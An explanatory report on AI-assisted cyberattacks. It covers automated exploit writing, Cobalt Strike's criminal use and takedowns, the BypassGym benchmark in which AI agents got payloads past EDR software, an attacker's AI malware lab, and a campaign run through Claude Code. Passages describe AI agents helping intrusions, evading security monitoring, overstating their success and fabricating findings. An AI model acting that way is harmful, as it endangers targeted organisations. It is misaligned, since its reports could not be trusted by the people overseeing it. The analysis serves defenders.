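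Timing explains part of the difference. SiliconANGLE notes that the September report covered the second quarter, which ended two months before the PaperCut campaign, whereas the November report described the most recent quarter. The two statements also concern different amounts of autonomy. exploit_agent automated the stages from patch to break-in, but a person had built it, given it access to the models and apparently decided which kinds of website to attack. Nothing published shows that it also completed the later stages of an intrusion alone. Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The headline of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) therefore goes further than Google did.

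What counts as "first" also depends on which step matters. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign in which an agent looked for vulnerable systems, downloaded public exploits and tried them on targets by itself. Like a Metasploit user, that agent relied on code other people had written, whereas exploit_agent wrote its own exploits and did not have to wait for anyone to publish one.

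This removes a delay that defenders have long relied on. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. Open-source agentic frameworks such as ARTEX have had a similar effect on other stages of an attack.

### How many flaws attackers exploit, and how soon

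If AI were turning a large share of patches into attacks, the number of exploited flaws should be rising. Google examined this in a study of January 2025 to August 2026, published on 30 September and reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been exploited.

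The danger has risen less than the increase in disclosed flaws suggests. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) explains that automatic numbering can inflate the total. The Linux kernel accounted for about 5,000 CVEs during the study, but Google did not see attackers use any of them as zero-days.

Exploited zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9, which is not far from the monthly rate in earlier years. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026) reports 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

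N-days grew faster than zero-days. Exploited flaws of all kinds rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, and subtracting the zero-days leaves two or three n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026. This would be expected if AI had made patches easier to exploit, but in the passage quoted by TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), Google says only that attackers may be finding AI more useful for n-days than for discovering zero-days. The numbers are also small enough that one busy group of attackers, or one vendor's release schedule, could change a month's total.

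The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported in late July that the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had not grown faster than before, although the national database had already recorded 45,207 new flaws that year. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets". This fits Mosk's finding that many more disclosures did not bring a measurable increase in exploited flaws. It does not refute Google's figures, because the catalogue has its own rules for inclusion and the article came out before the August jump in zero-days.

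However, counts of flaws can fail to reflect the main effect of automation. The PaperCut campaign compromised 440 installations through two flaws. Both count as zero-days because someone exploited them before the patch, even though the mass campaign came after it. If agents mainly let attackers reach more victims with each exploit, these statistics will barely change.

Published figures for the time to exploitation vary even more:

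- Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future told The Business Times that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026.
- Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says the gap between disclosure and exploitation shrank from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.
- SecurityBrief Asia cites an average of minus seven days from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company.

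The reports of these figures do not say how many flaws went into each average.

Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. It does not mean that defenders are usually a week too late. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch and three others four days after their patches. The average is minus seven days, but a company that installed each patch within three days would have been safe from attacks on three of the four flaws. Such averages also leave out flaws that nobody has exploited. A short average time therefore shows that a company should move quickly on the few flaws attackers want, but not that it has only 24 hours to install every patch.

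An AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-support software from the company BeyondTrust. According to Help Net Security, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven. The interval is close to PaperCut's, but here it is measured from the disclosure of a flaw that a defensive project had found.

### Hundreds of exploits that did not work

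On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits soon appeared online, but they did not work. Help Net Security quotes Google's complaint about a flood of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". TechRadar calls the PHP examples only "likely" to be AI-made.

The PHP episode and the PaperCut attack both began with a new patch and, probably, with people asking models to exploit the flaw it fixed. Code that resembles an exploit is easy to produce, but the PaperCut attacker also tested the code on patched and unpatched servers, built a practice network and kept revising the tools until they worked. Whoever posted the PHP exploits evidently didn't do this testing and revision, or did it without success. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench are meant to measure how well models write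 exploits under controlled conditions.

The failed exploits also make counts of public exploit code a less reliable measure of danger. Security staff still had to spend time checking each one while looking for signs of real attacks.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the wider reach of automated campaigns would probably make up for any fall in their success rate. If an attempt costs almost nothing, an exploit that works on one website in a hundred may still be worth launching at ten thousand, although the 9,900 failed attempts can leave traces in network records.

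## Cobalt Strike: a licensed tool, its stolen copies and the takedowns

The PaperCut exploit got an attacker into hundreds of networks. Cobalt Strike is software for what an intruder does after getting in. The American programmer Raphael Mudge built the early versions on top of Metasploit and began selling the product in 2012 through his company, Strategic Cyber LLC. HelpSystems, now called Fortra, bought Cobalt Strike in 2020.

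Testers use Metasploit mainly to find out whether someone could break in, and Cobalt Strike to find out whether the client would notice. At Tarnfield Freight, a testing team might put the product's payload, called Beacon, on one employee's laptop with the directors' consent. The team would then work quietly towards the customer records for three weeks while the security staff, unaware of the test, did their normal jobs. Cobalt Strike keeps a timeline of everything the testers do. The two sides can compare it with Tarnfield's alerts to see which steps the staff caught, how late, and which they missed.

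The exercise is only useful if it imitates a real attack well. Fortra writes that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", and that similarity also makes it attractive to criminals. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, which later led the main operation against stolen copies, the legal version comes with so many tools, training guides and videos that criminals need little skill or money to use it. It may also lower their risk of being caught, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that a company's security staff can struggle to tell a criminal's use of the program from an approved test.

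### How the maker screens buyers

Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing* lists prices from $3,540 per user per year. Fortra's staff check every order and trial request for signs of deception. They also check foreign customers against US sanctions lists and consider whether an organisation of that type and location would plausibly need the product. Only approved customers can download it, and Fortra reports all foreign sales and trials to the US government.

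The trial version of the software is also worse at avoiding detection than the full one, and the licensed version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates. An investigator who finds such a file after an attack could trace it to a buyer, but would need a subpoena or other legal order because the company does not disclose customer records on request.

Mudge described one refusal on the blog of Strategic Cyber LLC. A detective in a small-town police department had asked for a trial. The department was real and its location raised no concern, so an identity check alone would have let the request through. The company turned it down because it could not see why a small police force would need the product. A few days later, a strangely worded reply arrived from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier". Someone had apparently hacked the department's printer and was using its email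 account. The company phoned the police to tell them.

Other vendors are stricter. MDSec, a British security firm, began selling a competing product, Nighthawk, in 2021. MDSec's *Nighthawk* explains the firm's sales rules. The company asks who ultimately owns the buyer, because a criminal could set up a shell company. It sells at least three licences at a time, which excludes individuals and very small firms, and it has refused more enquiries than it has accepted. It does not let prospective customers install a trial copy on their own machines, because it considers such trials one of the most likely ways for a product to leak, and it says Cobalt Strike leaked this way. Instead, it offers them a demonstration or, rarely, access to a lab it controls.

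MDSec was responding to the security company Proofpoint, which had analysed Nighthawk and predicted that attackers would adopt it. MDSec complained that the analysis had exposed unpublished methods of evading EDR software, which criminals could now copy. A defender might reply that the companies whose products Nighthawk could evade also needed to know about these methods. Screening buyers does not settle the disagreement, because people who are refused the program can still learn how it works.

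### How the copies spread

Criminals avoided the check by stealing older versions, removing the licence controls and sharing the "cracked" copies. The National Crime Agency says criminals have downloaded these copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. Recorded Future lists the long availability of leaked source code among the reasons for the tool's popularity. In a 2021 statement, Cobalt Strike's maker conceded that people would inevitably misappropriate the product now and then.

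By then ransomware groups were using Cobalt Strike routinely. In 2021 attackers entered Ireland's public health service through a phishing email with a malicious spreadsheet. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* describes how they used a cracked copy of the tool, moved from hospital to hospital for weeks and took over more than 80% of the IT system before demanding a ransom. The service, which employed over 100,000 people, had to go offline. Attackers also used a cracked copy against Costa Rica's government in 2022.

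Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families that used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The link is to the families, so it does not establish that Cobalt Strike was used in every attack. Microsoft also saw groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies. Like free tools, stolen copies save such groups money and do not point to any one country.

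### The court order of March 2023

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association through which healthcare organisations share threat information, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft had won similar orders before, usually against the servers of a single malware family, but this one targeted a product that many unrelated criminals used.

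Microsoft and Fortra did not know who the criminals were. They based part of their case on copyright, because the cracked copies contained altered Fortra code and the attackers had also misused Microsoft's code. A copyright owner can object to an illegal copy wherever it appears, without knowing who is running it or whom they have attacked.

The order let the companies seize domains, the web addresses that infected computers used to find the attackers' servers. They could also notify hosting companies and national response teams, who would then take the servers offline. By March 2025 they had seized more than 200 domains and redirected the traffic, which cut infected machines off from their operators. Bob Erdman, a research director at Fortra, told Cybersecurity Dive that these domains were generally under US jurisdiction. Elsewhere the campaign depended on the cooperation of hosting companies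 and foreign police.

Microsoft wrote that it fully expected the criminals to try to recover from the takedown. Paige Peterson Sconzo of the security company Redacted similarly said in InformationWeek's *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* that court orders bring some relief until criminals change their tactics and servers.

### Operation Morpheus

The National Crime Agency spent more than two and a half years preparing a larger operation with police from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States. Europol coordinated it, and several security companies supplied information about the servers. In the last week of June 2024 the partners acted against 690 internet addresses hosting malicious copies, at 129 hosting providers in 27 countries. Police took down some servers and reported others to the providers. By the end of the week 593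 of the addresses, or 86%, were offline. The agency announced the result on 3 July.

The 86% is a share of the addresses the partners had flagged, and there were many others. Spamhaus, which tracks servers that criminals use and was a partner in the operation, found 3,348 Cobalt Strike command-and-control servers in the first half of that year, according to its *Botnet Threat Update* (2024). The 593 addresses came to about 18% of that total. In the following six months Spamhaus found 3,737, an increase of 12%. The operation may have prevented a bigger rise, and it certainly interrupted some attacks, but criminals can rent a new server in minutes and they seem to have done so.

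### What the 80% figure measures

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. It also reported that servers running these copies were now taken down, on average, less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks after detection worldwide.

Fortra produced the 80% figure itself. It knows the product better than anyone and can distinguish its customers' copies from stolen ones, but it has a commercial interest in the result and published neither its starting number nor its method. The figure measures a fall in copies, whereas The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* presents it in the headline as a fall in malicious use. The two can differ because a single server can control machines at dozens of companies or at none.

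Spamhaus's figures are hard to reconcile with an 80% fall by that date. Such a fall to the 3,737 servers it found in late 2024 would mean there were almost 18,700 in a comparable period two years earlier. But Spamhaus found only 16,796 command-and-control servers of all kinds in the first half of 2023.

The two organisations may have been measuring different things. Spamhaus adds up the servers it identifies over six months. If Fortra counted the servers running at a given moment, faster takedowns would reduce its total even if criminals set up as many as before. For example, if criminals set up 100 servers a week and each lasts ten weeks, about 1,000 are running at any time. If takedowns cut the average life to two weeks, about 200 are running, an 80% fall with no change in the number of new servers.

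When servers are shorter-lived, attackers lose contact with compromised machines and have to rebuild. But the benefit depends on how long an attack takes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed. A server that survives for nearly two weeks after its detection could last for the full length of many intrusions.

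### Whether attackers moved to other frameworks

If the campaign only persuaded criminals to change tools, their victims gained little. The obvious alternative is Sliver, a free command-and-control framework that the security firm Bishop Fox released in 2019. Testers use it for the same purposes as Cobalt Strike. The table gives the number of servers Spamhaus found for each tool.

| Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver |
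|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

There is no sign of a switch from Cobalt Strike to Sliver in the first year, since Sliver declined too. Both tools grew in Spamhaus' count for early 2025. The second half of that year was the first period in which Sliver rose while Cobalt Strike fell. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) then ranked Sliver first, after Cobalt Strike fell 68%, its largest drop since Spamhaus began tracking it.

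Sliver gained about 1,100 servers while Cobalt Strike lost more than 2,300. Even if every new Sliver server belonged to a former Cobalt Strike user, migration would explain less than half of the loss. Spamhaus does not know whether the takedowns, a change of tactics or both caused the decline. The decline came almost two years after Morpheus, in a period when the number of command-and-control servers of all kinds fell by 30%, and by 58% on Chinese networks. Hosting companies in China may have contributed as much to the decline as the police did.

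Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) reports an increase in Sliver servers in 2024, when Spamhaus saw a decline. It also reports an increase in Brute Ratel, a commercial rival of Cobalt Strike whose cracked version leaked in 2022. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes more than half of the offensive-tool servers it found in 2025 to Cobalt Strike, down from about two thirds in 2024. Metasploit came second with more than 10%, and RedGuard replaced Sliver in fifth place. Recorded Future cautions that it keeps adding new tools to its search, which by itself reduces Cobalt Strike's share.

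These figures all count servers, some of which belong to authorised testers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) instead covers investigations of actual break-ins. It says Beacon was the malware investigators met most often for five years in a row, then dropped to fourth in 2025. According to Help Net Security, Beacon's share fell from more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 to 2% in 2025. Mandiant had already put the figure at 15% for 2022, so about half of the decline came before the court order, when defenders were getting better at recognising Beacon. This decline is the strongest evidence that Cobalt Strike matters less than it did, but its timing suggests that the takedowns were not the only cause.

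No other framework replaced Cobalt Strike at the top of Mandiant's list. The two most common items in 2025 were a downloader from one large extortion campaign and the ransomware of the Akira group. Mandiant also describes intruders who bring few tools of their own, use what is already on the victim's network and imitate its administrators. Some attackers may therefore have stopped using Cobalt Strike without adopting another tool, and the resulting drop in server counts would look like a success even if they were still breaking into networks.

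Attackers still use Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) places it among the ten most common malware families and names its Beacon payload as one of the two kinds of malware most often associated with post-exploitation in that period. Mandiant's clients are mostly large organisations, which may see less of it than others do.

### Export controls on intrusion software

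Fortra's screening is partly a legal duty. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. Each member applies the arrangement's lists through its own laws, as it is not a treaty. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

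The members defined intrusion software broadly, as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or run outside instructions. The controls apply to products that create, deliver or direct this software, such as an operator's control program, and to the technical knowledge for developing intrusion software. The members left the software itself, such as the payload on a victim's machine, off the list because people would otherwise have needed a licence to carry an infected laptop across a border.

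When the US Department of Commerce proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, security researchers objected strongly. Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) explained that an export could include taking a laptop abroad or showing source code to a foreign colleague in the United States. The spyware firms had lawyers to handle the paperwork, but researchers feared that they would need a licence even to send a foreign vendor the details of a flaw in its own product. Companies responding to an attack often share technical information with offices in several countries within hours, and a licence could take weeks.

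The department received more than 200 comments, nearly all of them critical, and did not put the rule into force. American negotiators went back to the other members, who agreed on changes in December 2017. Sharing technical knowledge to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident no longer requires a licence. The earlier wording also covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, which could have included many ordinary security products. The members replaced that wording with the narrower "command and control". The United States adopted the controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022. It allows most exports without an individual licence but keeps restrictions on embargoed countries and on many government customers in countries such as China and Russia.

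Export controls limit whom vendors can sell to. MDSec's Nighthawk falls into the British category for intrusion software, and the company sells only to countries its general licences cover, including the EU states, the United States and Japan. The US government classifies Cobalt Strike under 5D002, the category for software with encryption functions, which has its own restrictions on countries and customers.

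But export controls do little to stop people who crack a program and post it on a criminal forum, because they do not apply for licences. Wassenaar also exempts software that is already in the public domain, so the controls on Nighthawk do not apply to Sliver, a free framework. This exemption protects open research, but it also means that anyone a British vendor turns away can use a free framework instead.

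### One owner, a licence and identifiable servers

Cobalt Strike belonged to one company, Fortra, which had standing to sue and a reason to keep paying for the campaign. Fortra could recognise altered versions of its own code, and it changed later releases to block the methods criminals used to crack earlier ones. Nobody is in the same position with Sliver. Bishop Fox can stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work, as they did after the later withdrawal of the AI framework ARTEX.

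Because Cobalt Strike required a licence, investigators could treat any cracked copy as illegal, whatever its user was doing, and the identifiers in licensed copies helped them tell customers from people using stolen copies. Sliver's licence, by contrast, lets anyone copy, change and run the program, and publishing it is lawful for much the same reasons as publishing Metasploit.

A stolen copy of Cobalt Strike was of little use without a server on the internet. Researchers could find many of those servers by scanning, and the companies hosting them could switch them off, though some were much slower to act than others. In late 2024, more than 60% of the command-and-control servers that Spamhaus still listed as active were on networks in China, whose police had not taken part in Morpheus.

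The same kind of search can find Sliver servers, and hosting companies can shut them down too. But Sliver has no illegal copies, so whoever reports a server has to show that the person renting it lacks permission to control the machines connected to it.

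## BypassGym: testing AI agents against endpoint security software

Beacon, Cobalt Strike's payload, became rarer in break-ins partly because defenders learned to recognise it. Getting a payload past security software has usually taken an experienced developer and many attempts. AI agents tried to do this against six security products in BypassGym, a benchmark from November 2026, and succeeded in 71 of 90 runs.

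### How endpoint security recognises an attack

The oldest method is to check files against signatures of known malware. At Tarnfield Freight, this would probably stop a standard Metasploit payload before it ran. The check is quick and causes few false alarms, but it does little against a program nobody has seen before.

Behavioural monitoring can catch new programs by what they do. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives the example of a document editor that starts a command shell. If an emailed invoice makes the word processor on a Tarnfield clerk's computer do this, that is reason for the security software to step in, even if the file is unknown. However, monitoring can only catch a program this way once it is running. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may also do only what an administrator would do on any one machine.

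The third method is to link events across machines. EDR, which the analyst Anton Chuvakin named in 2013, adds this to the other two. As *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021) explains, the software sends records from every computer to a central database and searches them for suspicious combinations as they arrive. One login from the clerk's laptop to the payroll server may be harmless, but forty at two in the morning almost certainly aren't. By the time such a pattern appears, the intruder may already have reached several machines, so the faster methods are still necessary.

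An intruder has to get past all three without seeing how the product makes its decisions. A change that satisfies one check can trigger another or break the program, and each failed attempt on a victim's computer may alert the staff. Careful attackers therefore test on their own copies of the security products first, while others pay someone else to get their programs past the checks. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that criminals already sell this service, and that buying it is cheaper and more effective than using AI.

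### What BypassGym measured

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent could write a program that runs a given command-and-control payload on a protected Windows computer without the security software blocking or stopping it.

Most earlier studies of AI-written malware submitted files to scanning services, sandboxes or offline detectors. A clean scan shows only that a file does not look suspicious. The program may not work at all, or it may work only until EDR software detects its behavior and stops it. Researchers have to run it on a real computer with the EDR product installed to find out.

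The researchers ran the tests on virtual machines. An agent's program first had to work on a machine without security software, which ruled out programs that went unnoticed only because they did nothing. It then had to run on a protected machine for about 80 seconds, connect to the operator's server, carry out a command and transfer files in both directions. If the program failed, the agent could revise it and try again, up to ten times.

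The payloads came from three public command-and-control frameworks, including Sliver. The researchers tested five models that they class as lightweight: DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GLM-5.3 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus. Each model had one run with every combination of payload and product, for a total of 90 runs.

The agents succeeded in 79% of the runs, and every model succeeded in more than half of its own. For comparison, the researchers ran each framework's standard program against the same products without an agent, and only 3 of 18 attempts succeeded. The security software was therefore much better at stopping known programs than new ones. In 17 runs, an agent revised a program that the security software had stopped, and the revised version no longer worked even on the unprotected machine. But 58 of the 71 successes needed only one test on the protected machine,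 whereas evasion used to require a long series of attempts.

Yuan and colleagues reran the 71 successful programs one to four weeks later, after giving each product a day to update, and 62 still worked. Nobody had used these programs in real attacks, so the vendors had fewer chances to learn about them than about malware that was spreading.

A program passed if the security software did not stop it, even if the software raised an alert. The researchers chose this rule because the products do not report alerts consistently, and they add that an attacker may not care about an alert if the commands still work. At Tarnfield, though, an alert might bring an analyst to the clerk's laptop within minutes. The 79% is the share of programs that ran, and some may have been detected.

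One run per combination is also too few to say much about any single model or product, although the total is more reliable. The researchers gave the agents working materials, so the result does not show how models would do starting from nothing. But stronger models might do better, unless they refuse more often than these agents, which refused in only 4 of the 90 runs.

The researchers reported their results to all the vendors and plan to release the benchmark's code, but not the finished programs. BypassGym raises Moore's problem again, because a benchmark that helps vendors find where their products fail could give attackers the same information.

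### An attacker with a similar laboratory

A criminal had built something similar months earlier. In May 2026 the security company Sophos noticed an unfamiliar computer registered under one of its customers' accounts, because files on it kept triggering alerts. According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, its analysts found the attacker there using AI agents to develop and test malware against several EDR products, including Sophos' own. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that the lab also had a Sliver server and, like BypassGym, a machine without EDR as a control.

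About a dozen agents with separate jobs, such as testing, documentation and setting up machines, produced nearly 80 modules. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the agents reduced weeks of manual trial and error to days, and the same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data. The time saved is the company's estimate, as nobody timed a human developer doing the same work.

A person still reviewed the results and decided what to try next. According to the agents' records, almost every module eventually got past the EDR products, but Sophos found that the documented test results did not necessarily support this. Sophos has an interest in that conclusion because its product was among the targets. But agents do sometimes overstate their success, and BypassGym avoids this problem by having separate software check every result. BypassGym's figures make it more credible that agents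 can do this work quickly, but not that they almost always succeed.

Sophos learned about the agents only because the attacker had left the whole project on a computer Sophos could examine. A finished program shows little about who or what wrote it, so Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

### Getting past one program and staying hidden

Google's report of 16 November 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. It describes attackers using ARTEX and other agentic penetration-testing frameworks in real intrusions. According to the report, as quoted by Help Net Security, these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" for now, leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. Google expects them to become stealthier as the models improve.

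The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. BypassGym's agents had to keep one program running on one computer for a minute or two. An agent in a real intrusion also scans the network, tries passwords and moves between machines, and any of these actions can get it detected. If an agent had a 79% chance of getting past the software on each machine, and the chances were independent, it would get past five in a row only 31% of the time. At Tarnfield the chances would not be independent, because all three hundred computers run the same product and a program that works on one will probably work on the rest. The agent could still be detected by what it does between machines, which BypassGym does not test.

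BypassGym also restored a clean machine after each attempt, so an agent's earlier failures never made later attempts harder. On a real network, records of earlier attacks remain. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran automated test attacks on an eight-machine network protected by a leading commercial EDR product. In early trials, alerts from previous attacks accumulated until the software treated the machines as high-risk. It then automatically isolated some of them and restricted user accounts, and several later attacks achieved almost nothing. The researchers had to clear the old alerts between trials to get usable results.

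Few tests of AI attackers include such resistance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that its cyber ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for raising alerts. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that supplies AI models to defenders, has run two studies that include defenders.

The earlier paper, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), tested AI attackers on several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders. Attackers captured between 41% and 100% of their targets when alone, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% against defenders. On one network, the attacker took all 16 machines when alone and none against a defender. On another, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed without a defender.

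On that second network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did. It still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender, because it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out of its own systems.

The later study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), reports 20 experiments in which an AI attacker imitated one of five state-backed groups. The defender, also an AI agent, had a 30-minute head start. The attacker won all ten experiments on a fairly open company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. In the other ten, on a network divided into isolated segments, the defender held out or reached a stalemate every time.

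The defender took between 8 minutes and more than two hours to detect the attacker, and in three experiments never did. Network scans and repeated password guesses usually gave the attacker away. None of the agents used traditional evasion methods, although several were imitating groups known for them, which fits Google's description of fast, noisy attacks. In one of the undetected attacks on the open network, the agent gained complete control in 84 minutes. In another, on the segmented network, the defender missed more than 80,000 password guesses, but the attacker did not take over any machines.

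Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network alone determined who won, but their experiments cannot quite show this because the two networks also differed in other ways. The open network contained preset passwords that the attackers could use, and an AI attacker facing no defender had needed about 4 hours to take it over, compared with about 48 for the segmented one. The results show that a well-built network can withstand an attack even when its defender misses it.

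### What detection misses

MITRE's yearly tests of EDR products count recording an action separately from recognising it as an attack, according to the analysis *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024). A record without an alert can help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't stop the attacker. Prinos and Brush found a similar gap between detection and prevention. In the tests at the start and end of their trials, the EDR product detected 86% to 100% of events but prevented at most about 15%. Both researchers work for the company that makes the attack software they used. They also turned on only a few of the product's optional protections, so another network could do better.

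*BypassGym* also summarises earlier research on coverage. A 2024 study of three companies' detection rules found that each set covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK, and that having a rule for a technique did not guarantee catching a real attack that used it. The 2021 *Empirical Assessment* tested eleven EDR products, and most of them neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks. The products have changed a lot since then, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

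Writing more rules does not necessarily help, because each one can raise false alarms. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or 2 to 13 a day, related to real attacks. Companies also hesitate to let the software block things automatically, since it may stop a program the business needs. Microsoft advises customers to run each new rule for 30 days without blocking anything, then make exceptions for legitimate programs.

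AI has made this harder even where nobody is attacking. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) reports on a week of Sophos' data, in which programmers' AI assistants set off rules written for human intruders. For example, the assistants read stored passwords, which used to be a strong sign of a break-in. Tarnfield's analysts may miss an intruder who behaves the same way if they exempt the assistants, but they will have more false alarms to check if they don't.

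### Advice to defenders

Hutchins thinks the usual failure comes after detection. In his account, the EDR software often raises the alarm, but analysts have to confirm it, managers discuss it and another department makes the repairs, which can take days. He cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to another machine or gain greater privileges. The whole organisation, not just its analysts, has less time than that to contain an attack. The average had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the only cause.

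He therefore argues that companies should strengthen their networks before an attack, change stolen passwords immediately and stop expecting AI to protect them. Faster analysis helps little if repairs still take half an hour. Google's John Hultquist disagrees, telling Hindustan Times that "we will have to embrace agentic defence" or risk falling behind.

Hutchins wrote in September that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, but Google's November findings have made that harder to defend. In the PaperCut campaign, the quickest takeover of a whole network took five minutes, which leaves almost no time for a person to respond. Hutchins's advice does not depend on how common such attacks are, though, and the segmented network in Balassone and colleagues' study supports it. AI can also do some of the work of strengthening defences. The defenders in both Alias Robotics studies spent part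 of their time securing machines, but one caused five incidents through overly aggressive changes, and another left a password where the attacker found it.

The published advice is mostly familiar. Sophos recommends prompt patching, multi-factor authentication, passkeys and EDR on as many machines as possible. In June 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency cut the deadline for patching the most dangerous flaws to three days under a binding directive, and Sophos reports that the agency cited AI as one reason. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that teams should watch for unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in the volume of activity, which can expose an intruder even when the passwords and software are legitimate. Google has written detection rules of this kind for ARTEX.

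## Two campaigns run with commercial AI models, 2025 and 2026

Both expert and inexpert attackers have used commercial AI services. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents, to attack about 30 selected organisations. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. A few months later Amazon found that someone with limited skills had used commercial models to get into more than 600 firewalls that had weak passwords and login pages exposed to the internet.

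### The espionage campaign

The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Over ten days, it traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations.

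An operator began each attack by entering a target into a framework that the group had built around Claude Code. Agents then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work, but waited for the operator's approval before breaking in. Once inside, they collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operator approved access to especially sensitive systems and made the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that a person made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The agents kept detailed notes, which let the group resume after a break and apparently hand its access to other teams.

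Very little of the software was new. The agents relied on open-source testing tools, which Anthropic lists only by type: network scanners, password crackers, programs for exploiting databases and programs for analysing compiled code. Most of the code the group wrote connected these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models operate other software. Anthropic worries that this kind of attack could spread quickly, because anyone can get the parts.

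Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided. Finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of the operator's. Extracting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of the operator's.

The operators had to check Claude's results because it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Operators can easily expose a false password by trying it, although the failed login may alert the victim. Recognising that a "secret" document is already public requires knowledge of the subject. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but does not give an error rate.

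### Missing evidence and an unclear percentage

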